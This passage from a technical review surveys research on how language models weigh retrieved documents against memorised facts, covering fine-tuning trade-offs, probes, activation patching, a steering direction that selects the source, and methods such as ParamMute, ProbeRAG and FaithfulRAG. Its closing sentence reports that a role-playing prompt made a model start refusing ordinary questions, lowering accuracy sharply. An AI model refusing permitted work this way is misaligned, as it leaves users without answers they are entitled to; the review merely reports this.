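The gains were largest on altered passages, although the training documents contained no altered facts. The models therefore learned something broader than the name-copying that swapped facts seem to teach. It also carried over to describing images, where models built on the document-trained versions mentioned fewer objects that were not in the picture than models built on the other versions.

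Some of the gain on text probably reflects familiarity with the format, because the other version was fine-tuned without documents. The advantage also narrowed as the researchers supplied more retrieved passages per question. They suggest that a model trained to trust its context is easily distracted by irrelevant passages, which matters for a search system that returns ten chunks at a time.

Replacing the true documents and answers in training with false ones lowered Llama-2-7B's average score from 59.2% to 53.6%, and its score on altered passages from 75.1% to 62.6%. A likely reason, as with the altered passages added to Alpaca, is that the training set had no genuine passages to balance the false ones.

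### Forgetting, or learning less

When tested without a document, the versions trained with documents answered fewer questions correctly than those trained without them. Lee and colleagues describe the loss as slight. For scale, their averages for Llama-3.1-8B imply that the version trained without documents answered about 48% of questions correctly when tested without one, if the averages weight tests with and without documents equally.

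*Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* suggests that the models gradually forget facts because a model that can copy every answer gets no practice in recalling them. Another possible explanation is that the version trained without documents learned more from the training data, because it had to memorise facts to predict the responses.

Lee and colleagues trained some models on false answers alone and others on the same answers with passages supporting them. The models trained with passages memorised fewer of the false answers and kept more of their original knowledge. KAFT's training on false passages had shown the same benefit. Supplying a document therefore reduces how much fine-tuning changes a model's memory, whether the change is useful or harmful.

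The effect also depends on which tokens count towards the loss. In one variant, the researchers trained the model to predict the document as well as the response. This variant gave better closed-book answers than the standard method but was worse at using documents. On Llama-2-7B, it averaged 53.7% with documents, barely above the 52.9% for the version trained without them. On altered passages it scored 55.8%, against 75.1% for the standard method. Predicting the document's text presumably stores its facts in the weights, which would make the model rely less on the document when it answers.

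### More relevant documents, weaker recall

In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) varied how useful the training documents were while keeping their number fixed. They proposed that if the context already contains the information a model needs, training can reduce errors by teaching the model to use the context instead of storing the information in its weights. They call this the Information Abundance Paradox.

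They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on multiple-choice exam questions in law, health, economics and psychology. Each question came with eight documents, of which zero, four or eight were about the question's field and the rest were about another field. For a psychology question about which condition produces symptoms similar to anxiety, for example, a relevant document explains that an overactive thyroid gland produces too much hormone, while an irrelevant one is about how firms set prices.

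The researchers tested the models on new questions with eight supporting documents, with none, or with eight that steered towards a wrong answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the five models, averaged over the four fields.

| Model and test | Before fine-tuning | 0 relevant in training | 4 relevant | 8 relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, supporting documents | 60.7 | 47.7 | 72.9 | 73.8 |
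| 0.6B, no documents | 23.4 | 28.6 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| 0.6B, misleading documents | 15.3 | 25.6 | 11.0 | 8.9 |
| 4B, supporting documents | 82.2 | 81.2 | 87.6 | 87.8 |
| 4B, no documents | 50.0 | 54.4 | 51.4 | 49.1 |
| 4B, misleading documents | 34.6 | 39.0 | 22.2 | 22.3 |
| 14B, supporting documents | 85.4 | 86.3 | 89.8 | 89.8 |
| 14B, no documents | 63.5 | 64.7 | 62.3 | 58.4 |
| 14B, misleading documents | 36.9 | 43.0 | 30.2 | 28.5 |

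Increasing the number of relevant documents in training from zero to eight improved accuracy on the test with supporting documents and reduced it on the other two tests. The 1.7B and 8B models showed the same pattern, although the 8B model's closed-book loss of 1.7 points could be due to chance.

Training with supporting documents is less worthwhile for larger models, because they already read such documents well. If every question comes with either supporting or misleading documents, training the 0.6B model on eight relevant documents beats training it on none when more than 39% of questions have supporting documents. For the 14B model, the threshold is 81%. A shop with well-kept pages would still benefit from training the 14B model this way, but only by about three points even if its pages were always right.

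The scores from before fine-tuning show that "loss" covers two different things. After training on eight relevant documents, the 0.6B model knew about as much as before, but missed the improvement that came from training on irrelevant documents. That improvement may partly reflect learning to answer in the required form. The 14B model's closed-book accuracy fell five points below where it started, which is a real loss. Training on irrelevant documents also made the models harder to mislead than they were before fine-tuning, probably because it taught them to ignore the supplied text. Comparing training on zero and eight relevant documents therefore overstates how much the relevant documents alone made the models easier to mislead.

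The researchers also tested whether the closed-book loss came only from the unfamiliar format of a question with no documents. They gave the models eight irrelevant documents, the same format used in training with zero relevant ones. The models trained on eight relevant documents stayed within half a point of their closed-book accuracy, between 3.7 and 7.5 points behind those trained on irrelevant documents, so the format did not explain the loss. The result is also mildly reassuring about irrelevant pages, such as a shop's page on delivery charges. These models recalled less, but an obviously irrelevant page did not weaken their recall any further.

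The experiment differs considerably from real retrieval. Each "document" was a single sentence written by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and all eight together usually came to fewer than 230 tokens. The supporting sentences were written to lead directly to the right answer, so training included few cases where relying on them would have been a mistake.

A developer may be able to limit the damage by choosing which weights to train. Uzunoglu and colleagues used eight relevant documents to train only the attention layers of some models and only the feed-forward layers of others. On the 4B model, training the attention layers gave 2.2 points higher accuracy than training the feed-forward layers when supporting documents were provided, but 2.9 points lower with no documents and 12.0 points lower with misleading ones. The two smaller models tested showed the same pattern, though their differences without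 documents could be due to chance. This pattern would be expected if the feed-forward layers hold most of the facts.

### What a longer context makes possible

Uzunoglu and colleagues found a similar trade-off in pretraining. They trained small models, with up to 750 million parameters, on long books cut into windows of 512 to 32,768 tokens. All models saw the same amount of text. Accuracy on closed-book questions and on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, peaked at windows of about 2,000 tokens and then declined. When the researchers filled long windows with unrelated 512-token pieces, performance at predicting text did not change with length, so window length alone was not the cause. But several SuperGLUE tasks supply a passage to read, so weaker memory can't easily explain the whole decline.

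They also offer a mathematical argument. Let τ stand for the facts behind the training data and W for the trained weights. The mutual information I(W; τ) measures, in bits, how much the weights reveal about those facts. Now define

I_k(ρ) = the smallest I(W; τ) that allows a model with k tokens of context to keep its average error at or below ρ.

If m is larger than k, then I_m(ρ) ≤ I_k(ρ). A model with the longer context can ignore the extra text and behave exactly like the model with the shorter one, using the same weights, so the minimum cannot rise as the context gets longer.

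Suppose there are 1,000 shops, each equally likely to allow 14 or 30 days for returns. To answer every question correctly without seeing the shops' return policies, a model must store 1,000 bits about them in its weights. If the right policy is always in the context, the model doesn't need to store any of these bits, but a model that has memorised all 1,000 return periods would also answer perfectly.

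The argument therefore shows that a model can perform adequately with less stored in its weights, but not that training will produce such a model. The loss measures prediction errors and doesn't reward a model for storing less. The proof itself gives the long-context model all of the short-context model's knowledge. The inequality also allows the two minimums to be equal, as they would be if the extra text were useless.

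Whether models learn the shortcut seems to vary by task. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained tiny networks to apply a rule, such as reversing a string, after seeing worked examples. Networks trained with more examples relied on them more in operations on bits and strings, and followed them even when they showed a wrong rule. Reliance did not change in digit-by-digit arithmetic, and it changed in a simple cipher only with the longest contexts. The training gradients shrank with more examples only in the tasks where reliance grew. The researchers take this as a sign that using the examples was easier than learning the rule, though gradient size measures this only indirectly.

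### Leaving facts out on purpose

For some purposes, a model that remembers fewer facts is the goal. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, tried to keep specific facts in a database and general language ability in the weights. They later renamed the result a limited memory language model. Its training and use have four steps:

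1. GPT-4o marks the facts in 1,000 documents, and the researchers use a filtered version of its work to train a smaller model to mark the rest of a Wikipedia collection. This produces a database of 54.6 million facts, such as Napoleon's date of birth.
2. The program inserts a lookup into the training text at each marked fact, giving the subject, the relation and the value that the database returns.
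3. The new model trains on this text from scratch. It learns to write the query, but the loss skips the returned value.
4. In use, the model writes a query when it needs a fact. The software finds the closest match in the database and inserts the value, and the model continues from there.

The method made small models more accurate. In biographies written by a model with 382 million parameters, the share of statements supported by a reference source rose from 14.0% to 31.9%, close to the 34.0% of the far larger Llama-2-7B. On a test of completing factual sentences, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 58.1%. Scores on general language tests stayed about the same.

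Deleting entries from the database made the model forget the chosen facts without retraining, but it kept its other knowledge and general ability. This is the clearest evidence that the looked-up facts were not in the weights. Facts cannot be deleted this way from a conventional model, which has no such entries.

The design also partly solves the problem of telling memory from text. When the model writes a query, there is a record of where the value came from, so nobody has to infer the source from the answer. But this covers only facts that can be written as a subject, a relation and a short value, such as "returns within 14 days". It does not cover a page of exceptions for sale items and opened software.

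Zhao and colleagues also compared the method with ordinary RAG, using models of 355 million parameters. The lookup model was more accurate in biographies, at 23.9% to RAG's 20.1%, but RAG was far better at completing factual sentences, at 75.8% to the lookup model's 58.7%. The comparison may be uneven, because the RAG model's scores without retrieval are identical to those of OpenAI's released GPT-2, which had not trained on the same text.

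### The cost to instruction following

Training with supporting documents can weaken instruction following as well as recall. *Dancing in Chains* reported a 37.9% fall in instruction following for Vicuna-7B in 2024. The short answers in the training data may explain much of this fall. Answers in the document tasks averaged 6 tokens for Natural Questions, 23 for a set of web-search questions and 76 for news summaries, compared with 305 in the instruction data. The fall was 22.0% among responses whose length had barely changed.

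Training on general instructions also made LLaMA-7B less faithful to documents. When the researchers trained it on document tasks first and general instructions second, its instruction-following score rose from 0.30 to 0.74, but its faithfulness in summaries and full-sentence answers fell from 0.82 to 0.55.

Mixing both kinds of data helped, and training the resulting model further on its own best answers helped more. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, automatic judges scored them for helpfulness and faithfulness, and the model then trained on the best ones. With 8,000 such examples, faithfulness improved by up to 18.8% over plain mixing, with no loss in instruction following.

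The documents themselves may not cause the loss. Lee and colleagues used the same responses to train both versions of Llama-3.1-8B, so the style of the answers did not differ. On seven tests of common sense, reasoning and language, the version trained with documents averaged 68.4% and the other 68.2%. These tests don't measure how well a model follows open-ended requests, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, developers who want to avoid the loss should probably start with document examples whose answers look like the ones users want.

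### Keeping both sources in use

The simplest way to preserve both reading and recall is to train on examples with and without documents. Lee and colleagues varied the share of examples with documents from none to all, keeping the total fixed. A larger share generally improved answers with documents and slightly weakened answers without them. An even split gave the best balance.

Two separate models worked slightly better than a single mixed model. The researchers sent each question that came with a document to the document-trained model and every other question to the model trained without documents. Over nine question sets, tested with and without documents, the pair averaged 56.7%, compared with 55.6% for the mixed model. A more compact setup, with one base model and two small sets of added weights, showed a similar pattern.

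The routing rule is too simple for most search systems because it checks only whether a document is present. In the experiment, every document supplied was relevant. A shop's search will usually find something, so if a question about returning an item brings up the delivery page, the rule would send it to the model with the weaker memory. A better rule would have to check first whether the document is relevant, as KAFT trained its models to do.

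Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, asked what kind of data makes a single model use both its memory and the text it is given, without any special training. They trained small networks from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people. During training, they tested how well the networks recalled those people, how well they used text about new people, and whether they relied on memory or the text when the two conflicted.

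When each document described a person only once, the networks learned to recall facts from memory but not to read them from the text. The researchers then put two differently worded descriptions of each person in the same document, shuffled among descriptions of two other people. The networks had to predict the first description from memory but could use it to predict the second. They learned to read first and to recall later, but when the text conflicted with their memory, they consistently followed the text.

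This changed when the researchers altered 1% of the facts in the first description and left the second one correct, so that copying was right only 99% of the time. Once a network's memory became more reliable than that, the network began to rely more on memory than on copying. It then had little need to read, and by the end of training it could answer only 31.5% of questions about new people from a text it was given. Document-trained models have the opposite loss, and the likely cause of both is that a skill decays when training no longer requires it.

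Uneven repetition largely solved the problem. In the first experiments, every person appeared equally often. When a few people appeared very often and most only rarely, as in real text, reading accuracy on new people rose from 31.5% to 84.0%. The network still had to read the text about rare people because it had not memorised them well enough. In conflicts, the networks relied on memory for the most common people and on the text for the rarest. This is sensible, since memory is most reliable for facts that a network has seen many times. Uneven repetition and errors in the data were both necessary. Without errors, the networks mostly followed the text even when their memory was strong, and with 10% errors, reading accuracy reached only 57.4%.

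Real models show some of the same behaviour. Checkpoints from Pythia's pretraining show that it learned to read before it learned to recall, and that it shifted from relying more on the text to relying more on memory. This is weaker evidence, because nobody varied Pythia's training data to find the cause.

Instruction tuning on TULU then reversed the preference. Pythia-6.9B followed the text in about 5% of conflicts before tuning and 78% after, and OLMo-7B went from 39% to 72%. Like other before-and-after comparisons, this one could miss a context-parametric inversion. Pythia also started far below the newer raw models described earlier, so the size of the change may depend heavily on the model and the test.

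Kim and colleagues suggest using errors in fine-tuning data to control how much a model relies on its memory rather than the text it is given. A developer whose system searches the open web could add some errors to the training documents, so that the model learns to rely on its memory when its confidence is high. A shop with carefully maintained pages would keep its training documents clean. In their small networks, 500 training steps on 1,000 invented people were enough to change this reliance in either direction. Clean data made a network that had favored memory follow the text more often, and data with errors made a network that had followed the text rely more on facts it had learned well.

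## Measurements inside the network: where the two sources separate

Kim and colleagues needed only brief further training to reverse which source their small networks relied on more, memory or text. The speed of this change suggests training may adjust an existing ability to select between the two rather than build a new one. Researchers cannot settle this from the networks' answers alone, so they have examined activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text.

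### Reading a state and changing it

A transformer processes text in layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. It keeps a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for every token, and each layer adds its results to those numbers. After the last layer, the hidden state at the final token determines the next word.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's hidden states. If a probe can predict whether an answer came from the document or from memory, the hidden states contain that information, but the model doesn't necessarily use it. For example, a probe could probably also detect whether a shop's page is long or short, which has no effect on the return period.

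In an intervention, the researcher changes the hidden state and checks whether the answer changes. The most common kind is activation patching, which needs two runs of the same model. Suppose the shop's assistant gets the 14-day page and an instruction to follow it, and answers "14 days". The researcher saves the activations from this run. In a second run, the instruction is to ignore the page, and the assistant would normally answer "30 days", but the researcher replaces one layer's activations with the saved ones. If the answer changes to "14 days", that layer carries information that affects the choice of source, because the two prompts differ only in the instruction.

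### Following or ignoring the document on request

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer from either source on request, then used patching on them. Each prompt contains a false statement (such as "The capital of France is London"), a question about it, and an instruction either to ignore the context or to answer only from it. The right answer is Paris if the instruction is to ignore the context and London if it is to use it.

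They scored the models by pair accuracy, which gives credit only if the model answers correctly under both instructions. For N pairs of question q and context c,

pair accuracy = (1/N) · Σ [A(q, c, follow) = a(q, c)] · [A(q, c, ignore) = a(q)],

where A is the model's answer, a(q, c) is the answer in the context and a(q) is the answer without it. Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. A model that always copies the document scores 0, although it is right half the time. A model that is right 95% of the time under each instruction scores about 90% if its errors are independent.

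The training data came from BaseFakepedia, a set of generated paragraphs that give false answers to 23 kinds of question, such as what a country's capital is or which company makes a product. After fine-tuning, versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B reached a pair accuracy of 85–95%. Llama needed only 2,048 training examples to reach about 90%. Without fine-tuning, it reached about 88% when the prompt included ten worked examples, so it could already do most of what the fine-tuning taught.

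The two-answer T5 model from 2022 had far more training but separated its sources much less cleanly. One likely reason is that T5 remembered few of the answers in its test. Llama must have known nearly all the facts in its test to score 90% on pairs.

The skill carried over only partly to other tasks. On questions that needed an extra step of reasoning, the fine-tuned model did slightly worse and the model with ten examples did much worse. Both did badly on arithmetic problems with a false premise, such as (5 + 1) / 2 given a context in which 5 = 9. A model trained with numerical instructions ("Context weight: 0") could also follow instructions in plain English, but a model trained in plain English had trouble with numerical ones, understandably, because nothing in its training explained what a context weight was.

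### Where the choice happens

Minder and colleagues then looked for the layers that determine the choice in the fine-tuned Llama model by patching attention outputs at the last token of the prompt. The model has 32 layers, so there are more than four billion sets to patch. To avoid testing most of them, they used the model itself to translate intermediate hidden states into words, which showed how strongly each layer's state favoured each answer.

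They used three kinds of paired prompts.

| What differs between the two runs | Example | What patching can locate |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction | "Ignore the context" or "Only listen to the context" | The choice of source |
| The question, with both runs ignoring the context | The capital of France or of Italy | The remembered answer |
| The statement, with both runs following the context | The capital of France is London or Rome | The document's answer |

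Patching layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the model's answer from memory to the document, or from the document to memory. When the patch switched the model to the document, however, the document's answer remained unlikely until after layer 24. This suggests that the middle layers record which source to use and later layers fetch the answer.

The two answers arrive through partly different layers, but layer 24 seems necessary for both, since patching could not transfer either answer without it. The researchers hypothesize that layer 24 uses the earlier choice of source to load the matching answer. If so, the model picks a source first, at least when an instruction tells it which one to use, rather than working out both answers and comparing them at the final token.

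### A switch along one direction

A model's choice between two sources could take up very little of its hidden state. Minder and colleagues looked for a single direction, u, that encodes this choice in the hidden state after layer 16. They ran pairs of prompts that differed only in the instruction and copied the part of the state along u from the first run into the second. They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted u so that the second run gave the first run's answer as reliably as possible.

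Once they had found u, they removed the instruction from the prompt and set the choice by hand. If h is the hidden state and u has length 1, the new state is

h′ = h − (u · h)u + cu,

where u · h measures how far the state already points along u. Setting c to 6 selects the document, and setting it to −6 selects memory. The rest of the state, which has 4,096 dimensions in all, stays the same.

With this one change, the fine-tuned model reached a pair accuracy of 83% without instructions, compared with 95% when it had written instructions. Changing the direction changes which source the model answers from, so the direction has a causal role as well as being readable by a probe.

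The same direction also worked in models that had never trained on the task. It gave the ordinary instruction-tuned Llama a pair accuracy of 73%, much higher than that model achieved with a written instruction about which source to use. In the raw model, with ten examples in the prompt, it worked even better than in the fine-tuned model. Without examples, the raw model scored 0%, probably because it had not learned to answer questions in the expected way. Fine-tuned versions of Mistral and Gemma had corresponding directions, each of which also worked in the untuned models of the same family.

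### What fine-tuning adds

These results support the idea that fine-tuning teaches a model to set a switch it already has. Minder and colleagues also measured how far apart the two instructions pushed the hidden state along u in different versions of Llama. This distance correlated with pair accuracy (0.908). On this account, a version that does badly at the task has the switch, but the instruction doesn't move it far enough.

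Some of the transfer is unsurprising, because the fine-tuning changed only the attention parts of an existing assistant and left most of the components that respond to the direction unchanged. The result in the raw model is stronger evidence, because the model in which the researchers found u had gone through all of Llama's instruction tuning, which the raw model lacks.

Setting the direction by hand had relatively little effect on the raw model after the researchers fine-tuned it on the task, which doesn't fit so well with the other results. They suggest this is because the model's weights had moved furthest from those of the model in which they found u. If so, training can also move the switch or build another one, and the direction is less fundamental than the other results imply. A more direct test would be to block this direction during fine-tuning and check whether the model can still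 learn the task.

The existing-switch account is still the most likely one for a finished assistant. It would explain why so few examples are enough, and perhaps also why training on swapped names did not help with altered quotations in Goyal and colleagues' experiments. The model may have learned to select the document for only one kind of passage.

Someone else still has to make the hardest decision, which is whether the model should use the document or its memory. A shop could set the switch to "document" for every question, but the experiments included no irrelevant documents, so they don't show what the assistant would then do with the delivery page. The method works best when the model can copy the answer. Models did better when the context stated that (5 + 1) / 2 = 7 than when it stated that 5 + 1 = 8 and left them to do the division. Yamin and colleagues found a similar weakness on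 questions that combined a false premise with a remembered fact. It is also unknown whether the direction affects other behaviour, such as how well the model follows instructions in general.

### Predicting the source in a conflict

In ordinary use, nobody tells the model which source to use, so a developer might want to detect the model's choice from its activations. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, using four models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters.

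They first recorded each model's closed-book answer to a set of simple facts, and kept it even when it was wrong. Then they gave the model a false statement followed by an unfinished version of the same sentence, such as "Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan. Elvis Presley is a citizen of". If the model wrote "Japan", they labelled the source as context, and if it repeated its closed-book answer, they labelled it as memory. They discarded all other answers. For the false statements, they chose the answers to which the model assigned the lowest probability, to make sure it had not learned them in training.

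To see whether the probes worked on unfamiliar kinds of fact, the researchers divided the facts into eight groups, such as geography, companies and religion, and tested each probe on a group left out of its training. The best probe, on Pythia-1.4B, was right 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It read the model's state at the end of the relation in the unfinished sentence, just before the model gave its answer. Probes on the first token of the prompt, which comes before any conflict, did no better than guessing.

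Models mostly followed the false statement, so the researchers discarded many of those cases to balance the two classes, leaving about 2,000 prompts per model. Accuracy depended on the random selection, with a standard deviation of up to 11 percentage points, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

A probe could also do well here by recognising famous subjects instead of detecting the source itself. Tighidet and colleagues found that models relied on memory more often for subjects that appeared frequently in a large collection of training text, so a subject's fame would predict the source better than chance. The test on the first token doesn't rule this out, because the first token of a name is often little help in identifying the subject. The probes also worked at the end of the false statement, before the model had reached the unfinished sentence. At that point they may have been using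 the subject's familiarity to predict which source the model would use.

The researchers acknowledge that their results are correlations, and that they tested only cases where the page and the model's memory conflict. In a search product, the two will often agree, and a probe trained on conflicts may have learned to recognise the conflict as much as the source.

### Forcing the model to recall or to read

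Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, avoided conflicts by giving the model only one usable source at a time. Their dataset, AttriWiki, starts from 20,000 Wikipedia pages. A program builds the examples in four steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini picks up to three names from each passage, leaving out numbers and dates.
2. The program asks the target model for each name in three ways without showing it the passage. If the model gets it right even once, the name counts as known.
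3. If the name is known, GPT-4o-mini removes it from the passage, so the model has to recall it. If the name is unknown, it stays in the passage, so the model has to read it. In that case GPT-4o-mini removes a different name, so that both kinds of passage have something missing.
4. GPT-4o-mini adds an unfinished sentence that asks for the name, and the model completes it.

For example, a passage about Paris might lose every mention of the Seine and end with "The river that runs through the city is called". A passage about a small town would keep the name of its river if the model could not name the river without the passage. This produced between 24,000 and 27,000 examples each for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

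The main probe is a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the activations and turns it into a probability. It first blends the hidden states of all layers:

h̄ = Σ αₗ hₗ, and p = σ(w · h̄ + b),

where hₗ is the state after layer l, αₗ is the weight that the probe learns for that layer, w and b are the probe's other learned values, and p is the probability that the answer came from memory. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

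Brink and colleagues report macro-F1, which gives each source a score that reflects both missed cases and false alarms, then averages the two scores. Guessing would score about 0.5. This probe scored 0.91 to 0.92 at the first word the model generated and 0.94 to 0.96 at the end of the name. A more complex probe did best, at up to 0.96. Using only the last layer gave lower scores, mostly around 0.84 to 0.87, because the middle layers carried more of the information.

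The wording of the passages explains a small part of the probes' performance. Passages with an unknown name more often contained words such as "born in" and "towns", while passages with a known name had broader terms such as "countries". Classifiers given only the text scored about 0.65 to 0.67. The probes do far better, so they must use something in the activations beyond wording.

A more serious problem is that the source of the answer always changes together with two other things in AttriWiki. When the answer comes from the document, the name is also obscure and appears in the passage, so a probe could detect either of those facts instead of the source. Brink and colleagues therefore tested the probe on other datasets and on several variants of SQuAD.

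| Test | Result | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD questions that the model cannot answer from memory, with their passage | 92–99.6% labelled as document | Whether the probe works on other questions with passages |
| Web questions with no passage | 95.5–99.6% labelled as memory | Whether it works on other questions without passages |
| Known facts with an irrelevant passage | 92% labelled as memory | Whether it only detects that a passage is present |
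| Passage that contains the answer's words in an unrelated context | 72.4% accuracy | Whether it only detects the answer's words |
| Facts that the model knows, with a supporting passage | 87.1% labelled as document | Whether it only detects that the model knows the fact |

The first two results are weak evidence on their own. All of the SQuAD answers should come from the passage, and none of the web questions has a passage, so a probe that detected only whether a passage was present would do well on both. The test with irrelevant passages is more informative, because that shortcut would fail there.

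The fall to 72.4% suggests that the probe relies partly on seeing the answer's words in the passage. The more complex probe fell to 54.1%, close to guessing, although it had scored slightly higher on AttriWiki. In the last test, the label might be wrong, because both sources could supply the answer and nobody knows which one did.

Brink and colleagues also tested the probe on real conflicts, which were absent from its training data. On prompts like those Tighidet and colleagues used, it scored 0.77 for Llama, 0.81 for Mistral and 0.79 for Qwen. Probes built with the 2024 method scored 0.64, 0.75 and 0.76. Brink and colleagues conclude that training without conflicts is preferable. That may be true, but their probe also read the state at the first generated word instead of the last word of the prompt, and it combined all the layers. Either difference could account for some of the improvement.

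For the shop's 14-day page, these scores of about 0.8 are a better guide than 0.96. A developer could use such a probe to flag answers for checking, but it would make too many mistakes to certify where each answer came from. The developer would also need a new probe for every new model, and perhaps after each round of fine-tuning.

Brink and colleagues also tested whether using the wrong source is associated with wrong answers. When the model had to rely on memory because the passage was irrelevant, answers that the probe traced to the passage were wrong up to 70% more often than those it traced to memory. When the model had to use the passage, answers traced to memory were wrong about 30% more often. These are relative increases, so an error rate of 10% would rise to as much as 17% in the first case and about 13% in the second. The source may not explain the whole difference, since a hard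 question could make a model more likely both to use the wrong source and to answer incorrectly. Many answers were also wrong when the model used the right source.

### Turning down the layers that hold facts

If the feed-forward layers store facts, weakening them might make a model rely more on its documents. *ParamMute* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a group of these layers, in the middle and later part of the network, that were unusually active when models gave unfaithful answers. The method of the same name suppresses their activation and then trains the model to use retrieved text, a step called calibration.

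ParamMute improved on plain RAG by 54.63 percentage points on ConFiQA, which uses altered passages, but by only 6.17 on CoFaithfulQA, a new benchmark in which the document is accurate and the model's memory is wrong. The large gain therefore comes from getting models to accept invented facts. CoFaithfulQA is closer to what a shop using RAG wants, because the shop's documents are accurate too.

When the parts of the method were tested separately, suppressing the layers added almost nothing to the share of answers that matched the document, so most of the gain in that share must have come from the training. KAFT, the training method from 2022, often matched or beat ParamMute, and it needs no measurements inside the network.

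The layers were more active during unfaithful answers, but turning them down did little to make the model give the document's answer, so the correlation does not establish that they cause unfaithful answers. They may respond to a conflict between the sources without determining which one the model uses, or the model may be able to recall the same facts in other ways. The direction found by Minder and colleagues is a much more precise target, because setting it selects a source without changing the rest of the hidden state.

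### Marking the conflicts for the model

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* uses a probe during training and afterwards. Its method, ProbeRAG, dates from October 2025 and looks for conflicts between the document and memory, which is a different property from the source of an answer. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4o splits the document into single statements, and a search keeps those most similar to the question.
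2. The model reads each statement, and a probe judges from the hidden state whether the statement conflicts with what the model remembers.
3. The program puts special markers around the conflicting statements.
4. Fine-tuning teaches the model to answer from the document and to pay more attention to the marked text.

The training loss for the last step is

L = (1 − λ) · L_answer + λ · mean(1 − αᵢⱼ),

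where αᵢⱼ is the attention that token i gives to a marked token j, averaged over the marked tokens and the tokens that can attend to them. L_answer is the usual loss for predicting the right answer, and λ sets the balance between the two. Accuracy was highest with λ between 0.1 and 0.3. Higher values increased attention to the marked text but made the answers worse, presumably because the model neglected the question and the rest of the document.

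The probe learned from a dataset of facts before and after editing. It was correct in 97% of cases on that dataset with Llama-3.1-8B, 87.5% on ConFiQA and 82% on a version of SQuAD with altered facts. The next table compares methods on the same Llama model by the percentage of answers that exactly match the document's answer. All the trained methods used ConFiQA's training questions.

| Method | ConFiQA, one fact | ConFiQA, several false facts | FaithEval | SQuAD, altered |
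|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document, no training | 49.0 | 22.5 | 53.1 | 46.0 |
| Prompt presenting the document as someone's opinion | 67.4 | 57.3 | 15.1 | 47.7 |
| Context-DPO | 76.7 | 67.7 | 53.7 | 45.8 |
| CANOE | 77.7 | 74.2 | 56.3 | 49.7 |
| ParamMute | 73.2 | 60.9 | 56.2 | 48.5 |
| ProbeRAG | 91.7 | 87.7 | 64.4 | 53.3 |
| ProbeRAG without the probe | 86.4 | 79.3 | 47.6 | 44.1 |

ProbeRAG has the highest score on all four tests, but the last row shows that the probe provides only a small part of its gain on ConFiQA. Without the probe, the method improves on the untrained model by 37 points on questions with one fact, and the probe adds about five more. Most of the gain on ConFiQA probably comes from selecting the relevant statements and training on the same kind of question.

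The probe matters more on the other two datasets, where the method without it does slightly worse than no training. Even there, its contribution is hard to isolate, because removing the probe also removes the markers, so the extra attention loss has nothing to act on.

A better test kept the markers but varied the probe's accuracy. On FaithEval, a random probe gave an F1 score of 60.3, slightly below the 61.7 without a probe. A probe with 86.7% accuracy gave 74.4, so the markers help only if they are in the right places. How F1 depends on probe accuracy is less clear, since a weak probe with 56.4% accuracy gained four points.

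The comparison with other methods needs caution. On Qwen3-8B, Context-DPO scored within 0.3 points of the untrained model on every test, which suggests that its training had barely changed the model. Bi and colleagues had reported a large gain from Context-DPO with an earlier Qwen model. ProbeRAG also scored lower than AdaCAD, which only adjusts how the model picks its words, on altered SQuAD with Qwen3-8B (55.7% against 67.4%).

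ProbeRAG always responds to a conflict by following the document more closely. The same probe could instead trigger a warning or a second search, which might suit a shop better because a conflict can also mean that the document is wrong.

### Does suppressing memory harm reading?

In *FaithfulRAG*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) object to methods that suppress a model's memory to make it faithful to a document. They argue that a model needs what it knows to make sense of the document, so suppressing its memory causes new reading mistakes.

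They used two question sets with altered passages, SQuAD and MuSiQue, the second of which requires several steps of reasoning. They sorted wrong answers into memory errors, where the model kept its remembered answer, and reading errors, where it dropped that answer but took the wrong one from the passage. They compared plain RAG with prompts that instruct the model to trust the document and with decoding methods that give the document more influence over each word the model picks. The figures are percentages, and each total is the sum of the two kinds of error.

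| Method | MuSiQue: memory | MuSiQue: reading | Total | SQuAD: memory | SQuAD: reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 13.6 | 5.2 | 18.8 | 16.4 | 7.1 | 23.5 |
| Prompting | 9.0 | 6.4 | 15.4 | 9.0 | 14.1 | 23.1 |
| Decoding | 7.3 | 14.3 | 21.6 | 9.0 | 16.4 | 25.4 |

On average, the decoding methods reduced memory errors by 6.4 points and increased reading errors by 6.7 (the paper swaps these two figures). They therefore made the models more faithful by one measure but less accurate overall.

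Some of the added reading errors may be former memory errors rather than a sign of damage. A model that can't find the answer in a hard passage may fall back on memory. If a prompt stops it from doing so, it will guess from the passage instead, which turns a memory error into a reading error. This would explain the results of prompting on SQuAD, where memory errors fell by 7.4 points and reading errors rose by 7.0. It can't explain all of the results of decoding, because there the total number of errors rose.

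The methods usually reduced accuracy only slightly when nothing in the passage contradicted the model's memory. On unaltered SQuAD passages, plain RAG was right 95.2% of the time. One decoding method lowered this to 91.1%, and another left it almost unchanged at 95.1%. A role-playing prompt caused the largest losses, reducing accuracy on unaltered MuSiQue passages from 84% to 38.3% because the model began refusing to answer.

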